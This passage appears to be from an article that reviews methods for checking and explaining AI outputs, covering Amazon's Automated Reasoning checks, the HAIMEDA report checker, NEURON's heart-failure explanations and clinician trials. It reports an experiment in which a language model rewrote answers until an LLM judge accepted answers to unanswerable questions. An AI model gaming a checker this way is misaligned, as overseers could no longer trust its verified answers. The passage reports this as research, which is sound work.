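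The translation of the conversation can go wrong too. AWS warns that if `tenureMonths` is vaguely defined, the models may not convert "2 years" to 24 months. They may also leave out information that the policy has no variable for. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks might accept that a student with a fake doctor's note can hand in homework late, if no variable records whether the note is fake. The system also takes the user's statements, such as that the employee works full-time, as premises without checking them, so "valid" means that the answer follows if those statements are true.

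These problems are common to systems that translate language into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that language models usually write well-formed logic but often get the meaning wrong, and that nobody yet has a general way to prove a translation correct. On the related matter of rules, Neha Rungta of AWS told AIwire, "You don't have the rules of the entire world" (*Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems*, 2024).

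### What review adds

In the Ryanair study, people spent several hours correcting the rules. The researchers then compared the system with and without these corrections on 62 test answers. Without corrections, it approved 11 of the 44 valid answers and 2 of the 18 others. With corrections, it approved 20 valid answers, nearly twice as many, and none of the others. The evidence that corrections reduce wrong approvals is weaker, because a system that still approved one faulty answer in nine, the uncorrected rate, would have a 12 percent chance of approving none of 18. The reviewers had also seen some of the test questions while making corrections, and only about a third were new.

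Long policies take much more work to check. The software produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. At two minutes per rule, reading them all once would take about 49 hours, and a reader who checks rules one at a time can still miss a conflict between two of them. To help reviewers, AWS links each rule to the sentences it came from. It also introduced tools for refining policies in June 2026. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well a policy is defined.

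### Rewriting answers until they pass

The checks only report a verdict, and the company's own software determines whether to send the answer, block it or have the chatbot try again. For a satisfiable answer, the report includes one situation in which it is true and one in which it is false. If the situations differ in whether the employee works full-time, the chatbot can rewrite "Yes, you are eligible" as "Yes, if you work full-time". On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9 to 46 percent. The system itself classified the answers as valid, so some of the new approvals may be wrong.

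A separate experiment provides better evidence for using logic here. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers for up to ten rounds until a checker accepted them. No answer should pass for the 14 questions that the documents can't answer. A single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge eventually accepted answers to all 14, three such models that had to agree accepted answers to 9, and Amazon's system accepted an answer to one. A language model can apparently learn to write answers that another language model will accept, but this works much less often with the solver.

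Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and a rewritten answer has to be checked again. That may be too slow for a customer asking about a refund, but a human agent would often take longer.

According to An and colleagues, organisations use the product in education, finance and logistics. AWS's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* describes drug companies that check whether approved evidence supports their marketing claims, utilities that check emergency procedures, and legal departments that look for mandatory contract clauses. These examples show demand but don't measure accuracy. The published measurements come from AWS's own researchers, who used a non-public version of ConditionalQA, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. The most useful independent test would use mistakes that chatbots made with real customers.

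### A checker from Bamberg

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), at the University of Bamberg, avoid translating prose into logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* describes their system, HAIMEDA, which helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. The expert must keep his cases confidential, so the language model, a Llama 3 variant with 8 billion parameters, runs on his own computer.

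HAIMEDA applies logic only to the information that goes into a report. Before the model may describe the damage, for example, the program requires one of two combinations:

(device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party involved).

If the serial number is missing, the second combination can still be enough. The program can look up these fields directly, so this step requires no translation that could introduce errors.

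Other methods check the finished text against the source material. For dates, numbers and identifiers, the program looks for an exact match, ignoring formatting. It would accept 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03, but would flag a serial number that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. For whole statements, it measures how similar they are to the source in wording and meaning. The researchers tested each part 100 times, with invented details added or required ones removed.

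| What the program checked | Invented content found | Missing content found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required input fields | not tested | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The perfect score is for the easiest task, finding an empty field. An exact comparison should also catch every wrong date or serial number, so the program probably missed 17 percent of them because the text patterns failed to extract them.

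The table also omits false alarms. A checker that flagged every sentence would find all the invented content, just as one that approved nothing would have perfect soundness. False alarms would take up the expert's time, and his final review did take twice as long with HAIMEDA. He finished reports 30 percent faster overall because writing took half as long, but the comparison covers only three reports written with the system and three without it, all by the same person.

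The two systems catch different mistakes. HAIMEDA compares a report with the facts of the case, while Amazon's checks test whether a conclusion follows from general rules. On the dialysis ward, the first method could confirm Tuesday's blood pressure reading, and the second could check the recommendation to remove fluid more slowly against the hospital's protocol. HAIMEDA also looks for source details missing from the text, so a similar program could detect that a note omits a new antibiotic. However, it might also flag the many details that a good note leaves out.

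## Plain-language explanations of a heart-failure model

A hospital that already has an accurate model may prefer to keep it and add explanations that busy doctors can read. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) present such a system for patients with acute heart failure. One program predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, a second estimates how much each of the patient's measurements contributed to the prediction, and a language model explains the result in a few paragraphs. Another language model rated these explanations highly, but they leave out part of what the prediction depends on, and nobody has yet tested whether they help doctors.

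### Adding SNOMED CT to the prediction

The researchers used 13,659 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. The patient died in 2,103 of these stays (15 percent). The basic model uses 18 variables from the first 24 hours, such as age, urine output and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

NEURON adds the patient's SNOMED CT codes in two forms. The first is a count of the codes under each broad category, which a doctor could read. The second is an embedding. A program gives every SNOMED CT term a list of 32 numbers, so that terms close together in the ontology get similar lists. NEURON averages the lists for the patient's terms, giving rare terms more weight, to produce 32 numbers that have no names.

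Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this with four kinds of model. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived.

| Model | 18 variables | With embedding | With embedding and counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
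| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

XGBoost therefore ranks 77 of every 100 such pairs correctly instead of 73. The improvement is modest, but it appears in all four models and is probably not due to chance.

However, it may have little to do with the ontology's structure. The 18 variables include no diagnoses, so the codes add new information, and a plain list of the same codes might have helped as much, but the researchers did not test one. If the codes come from billing records, which hospitals complete after discharge, they may also include complications that nobody knew about in the first 24 hours.

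XGBoost had a higher AUC with the ontology, but at the threshold the researchers used, it flagged 18 percent of the patients who died, compared with 20 percent without the ontology.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

NEURON explains its predictions with SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a made-up example, a model predicts the risk of death from BUN and urine output, and a patient has high BUN and low urine output. The model's prediction depends on which of these two measurements it is given.

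| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 10% |
| High BUN only | 18% |
| Low urine output only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

If the model learns about BUN first, the risk rises by 8 points, from 10 to 18 percent. If it learns about BUN second, the risk rises by 16 points, from 14 to 30. SHAP takes the average, so BUN gets

½(18 − 10) + ½(30 − 14) = 12 points.

In the same way, urine output gets ½(14 − 10) + ½(30 − 18) = 8 points. The two contributions and the starting risk of 10 percent add up to the predicted 30 percent. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which the features could be added. Eighteen features have about 6 million billion orders, so programs use mathematical shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

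The contributions always add up, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed for NEURON, but they can still fail the removal test for faithfulness. If a tester hides the urine output, the risk falls by 12 points, from 30 to 18 percent, although SHAP assigned urine output only 8 points. This happens because the two findings together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP divides the extra risk equally between them. A different model, in which high BUN always adds 12 points and low urine output always adds 8, would have the same SHAP values.

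Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, hiding random features and comparing the change in the model's output with the change that SHAP predicted. The average squared difference was 0.022. If the output is a probability, the typical error is about 15 percentage points, which is large given that 15 percent of the patients die.

### From numbers to prose

Ordinary software ranks the features by their SHAP values and lists each one with the patient's measurement and the direction of its effect. It adds thresholds from the medical literature, such as a BUN of 43 milligrams per decilitre, along with the patient's SNOMED CT terms and passages from the notes. Qwen2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, turns all this into prose. The prompt includes an instruction not to mention SHAP or the model's internal mechanics.

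In the published example, the plain-language explanation attributes the patient's risk to high BUN, low urine output and low blood oxygen, which it calls "likely due to pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs). It recommends closer monitoring of kidney function and more help with breathing.

Only some of this explains the prediction. SHAP can show that low oxygen raised the predicted risk, but not what caused the low oxygen. The remark about fluid must have come from the notes or from the language model's general knowledge. The recommendations can't have come from a model that only predicts death. All of it may be medically sound, but a doctor reading it can't tell which statements describe the prediction.

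The prose also leaves out the embedding. Nobody can connect its 32 numbers to named findings, so the researchers combined them into a single item and did not require the prose to cover it. They write that embeddings help accuracy but not "narrative clarity". For XGBoost, the embedding provided half the gain in AUC. If it raised one patient's predicted risk by 10 points, the doctor would read about BUN and urine output but not about the embedding's effect.

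### Who scored the explanations

The researchers report that the prose scored 0.807 on "human-aligned" measures, against 0.558 for SHAP. The ratings came from another language model, gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, and no humans took part. The model compared the prose with a plain text version of the SHAP values, and the overall score is the average of four ratings.

| Rating by the language model | SHAP as text | Prose |
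| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The two versions are nearly equal in faithfulness, and almost all of the lead comes from the other three ratings. The list of contributions wasn't designed to help readers make sense of a case, so its low score for that is unsurprising. A fairer comparison would add normal ranges and a line on what each measurement means to the same list.

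Even the faithfulness rating is an opinion about the text, because the judge, like the specialists who reviewed DeepRare's references, did not examine the computation behind the answer. The scores are averages over 30 runs, but the runs seem to have repeated the explanation of one patient's stay, so the scores show little about other patients.

Two other measures come closer to a real check. The features mentioned in the prose accounted for 94 percent of the total SHAP contribution, excluding the embedding and very small contributions. But the prose gave the name, value and correct direction for only 72 percent of the items it should have covered. Both figures compare the prose with SHAP, which is itself an approximation. The researchers did not change a patient's data to see whether the prose correctly predicted how the model would respond.

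The language model also produced false statements, despite strict rules in the prompt. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed she wasn't. The larger Qwen model was more reliable, and the best current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. A hospital could also print the list from the ordinary software next to the prose, so that a doctor could spot a drug the model had wrongly added. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend using the prose alongside SHAP, not instead of it.

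### Why a short explanation must lose something

A better language model would invent less, but it would still lose information by keeping an explanation short. Suppose a risk model uses five yes-or-no facts about a patient, which gives 32 possible kinds of patient, and labels each kind "high risk" or "low risk". There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign these labels, and each is a possible model.

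If an explanation can be at most 20 binary digits long, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151 possible explanations, and each can describe at most one model exactly. So at most one model in 2,048 has an exact explanation that short, whatever language the explanations use. With 18 yes-or-no facts there are 262,144 kinds of patient, and exact explanations of most possible models need nearly that many binary digits.

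This argument concerns most possible models, and the one a hospital uses could be among the simple ones. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a result for any particular model f. Its complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. Suppose an explanation g is also a program, and it agrees with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) can't be larger than K(g). It follows that if

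K(g) < K(f),

the explanation must differ from the model for at least one input. (Rao's version allows for a small constant.)

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or which ones. The only error could be for a combination of findings that no patient has. The proof also doesn't show that large networks are hard to explain, because a network with a million weights may have learned a rule that one sentence can explain exactly. Nobody can settle whether a network is hard to explain by calculating K(f), because no program can compute it for every model.

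Rao also makes the stronger claim that, for models with random outputs, any explanation even slightly shorter than the complete list of outputs is wrong at least a quarter of the time. This can't be right, because an explanation that listed nine-tenths of the outputs and answered "low risk" for the rest would be wrong only about 5 percent of the time. The proof's calculation supports the claim only for explanations up to about 18 percent as long as the list.

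A readable generator loses information for a similar reason, as when a tree-structured Bayesian network leaves out an arrow. That omission introduces errors into the synthetic patients, while the loss in NEURON leaves the predictions unchanged but gives doctors mistaken beliefs about them.

### A rule that is right for 920 patients

How much a short explanation loses, and for whom, depends on the model and the patients. Suppose a hospital has a complex model that rates heart-failure patients as high or low risk, and an analyst summarizes it with the rule that a patient is at high risk if BUN is at least 43 and systolic blood pressure is 90 or lower. The rule and the model agree on 920 of the 1,000 patients the analyst checks.

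The other 80 patients are all on norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The drug keeps their pressure above 90, so the rule rates them as low risk. The model also takes the drug into account and rates them as high risk.

| Patients | Number | Rule agrees with model | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not on norepinephrine | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| On norepinephrine | 100 | 20 | 20% |
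| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

For patients on norepinephrine, who are among the sickest, the rule misstates the model's rating four times out of five. A doctor who knows only that the explanation is 92 percent accurate overall has no reason to trust it less for these patients. Reporting accuracy by group would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to group patients by this drug.

The analyst could add "or the patient is on norepinephrine" to the rule. The longer rule agrees with the model on 980 patients but not on the 20 who are on the drug and whom the model rates as low risk. Each further exception would make the rule more faithful to the model but harder to remember.

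### Explaining one patient at a time

The theorem may not apply to an explanation of a single case, because such an explanation doesn't have to match the model everywhere. For example, the two-factor rule is exact for the 900 patients who are not on norepinephrine, so a doctor can rely on it for any of them, provided the explanation states where the rule applies.

Rao shows that if a model's output changes gradually, one number is enough to describe it near a given patient, however complex it is elsewhere. If the predicted risk changes by at most L per unit of difference between patients, then everyone within a distance of δ/L from that patient has a predicted risk within δ of that patient's. Rao also claims that explanations can stay very short for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof doesn't count the space needed to record the model's different values in each part of the neighbourhood.

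Even in the simple case, "Patients almost identical to this one have a risk of about 30 percent" is accurate but gives no reasons. An explanation that gives reasons has to cover what the model would have predicted if some findings had been different or missing, and summarizing those predictions loses information again. In the example with BUN and urine output, SHAP reduces four predictions to three numbers: the starting risk and two contributions. With 18 features, it reduces 262,144 predictions for a single patient to 19 numbers.

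### Preference and understanding

Since some loss is usually unavoidable, it matters what people do with the explanations. Many studies measure whether people like them. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) showed 14 clinicians in Bangladesh three cases of pregnant patients, each with a predicted risk. One explanation combined SHAP with hand-written rules about age, blood pressure and blood sugar, another used SHAP alone, and a third gave little more than the score. The clinicians preferred the combination in 30 of 42 choices (71.4 percent). In 54.8 percent of their answers, they said they would trust it in practice.

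However, the clinicians rated the clarity of the combined explanation at only about 3 out of 5, and for the high-risk patient they preferred it to SHAP alone by only eight to six. All 14 had less than five years of experience. The combined explanation also included everything in the SHAP explanation, so the result may show only that clinicians like more information.

People's preference for an explanation is little evidence that it is right. For example, according to SHAP, the model's most important feature was the patient's access to healthcare, but the original records contained no such information. Yesmin and colleagues had added artificial scores derived from regional statistics.

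Another study, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found that heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, although one clinician told the researchers, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is". Most participants found the charts intuitive after a short introduction, but that does not show they read them correctly.

Preferences can also depend more on format than on content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method that removes one feature and reports how the prediction changes. In the example above, occlusion would assign 16 points to BUN and 12 to urine output. Each figure is correct for removing that feature alone, but they add up to 28 points when only 20 need explaining. Members of the public and medical students felt they understood occlusion better and trusted it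 more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between occlusion as text and SHAP as a chart. The participants may simply have preferred sentences, which would also favour NEURON's prose.

These ratings measure whether people feel they understand. A direct test would be to show them an explanation, change one of the patient's measurements and ask what the model will now predict. Someone who relied on the SHAP values in the example would expect a risk of 22 percent without the urine output, but the model predicts 18 percent.

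Whether clinicians accept advice is closer to a measure of behaviour, but it is still ambiguous because greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that clinicians were more willing to accept a system's advice when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or no explanation.

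### Decisions with right and wrong advice

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare the same prediction with and without it. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when a heat map also marked the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. The prediction clearly helped, but the heat map's additional gain was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered, about one in six, to be at low risk of bias.

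Tests should also include cases in which the AI is wrong, as Jabbour and colleagues did in a trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians assessed nine descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, and about half saw explanations with the AI's predictions. With a standard model and explanations, their accuracy rose by 4.4 points over their accuracy without AI, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With a model the researchers had deliberately biased, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Explanations should have been most useful there, since they could have revealed that the model was using the wrong evidence.

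A newer trial found more encouraging results for explanations in prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no help, and by 7.2 points compared with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly raise accuracy compared with no help.

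Spitzer and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors catch errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its advice 30 percent of the time, about the same as the 25 to 31 percent among those who saw little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw the list did much worse, following its wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases. Compared with the plain diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice.

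GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 percent of cases compared with 75 percent. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was not significant in an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so surveying their opinions would not have revealed any difference that existed.

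*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is probably the study most relevant to NEURON, because it also used a language model to write reasons for a separate model's predictions. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. The prediction model classified 10 of each person's 12 images correctly. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the model's prediction.

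| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the language model supported the mistake by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

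Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right five times out of six, people gained 2.9 points on average. If they deferred just as much to a less accurate AI, the explanation would do more harm than good if that AI was right less than about 58 percent of the time. An average gain can come entirely from deference, even if no one understood the prediction.

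The study's 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, and were better at resisting wrong advice. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But the explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist. In both groups, people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion did worse when the AI was wrong.

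Chandrasekaran and colleagues next plan to survey clinicians about NEURON. The survey will show whether doctors like its plain-language explanations. To learn whether the explanations improve doctors' decisions, the researchers would also need a comparison group that sees only the predicted risk, and enough patients for whom that prediction is badly wrong.
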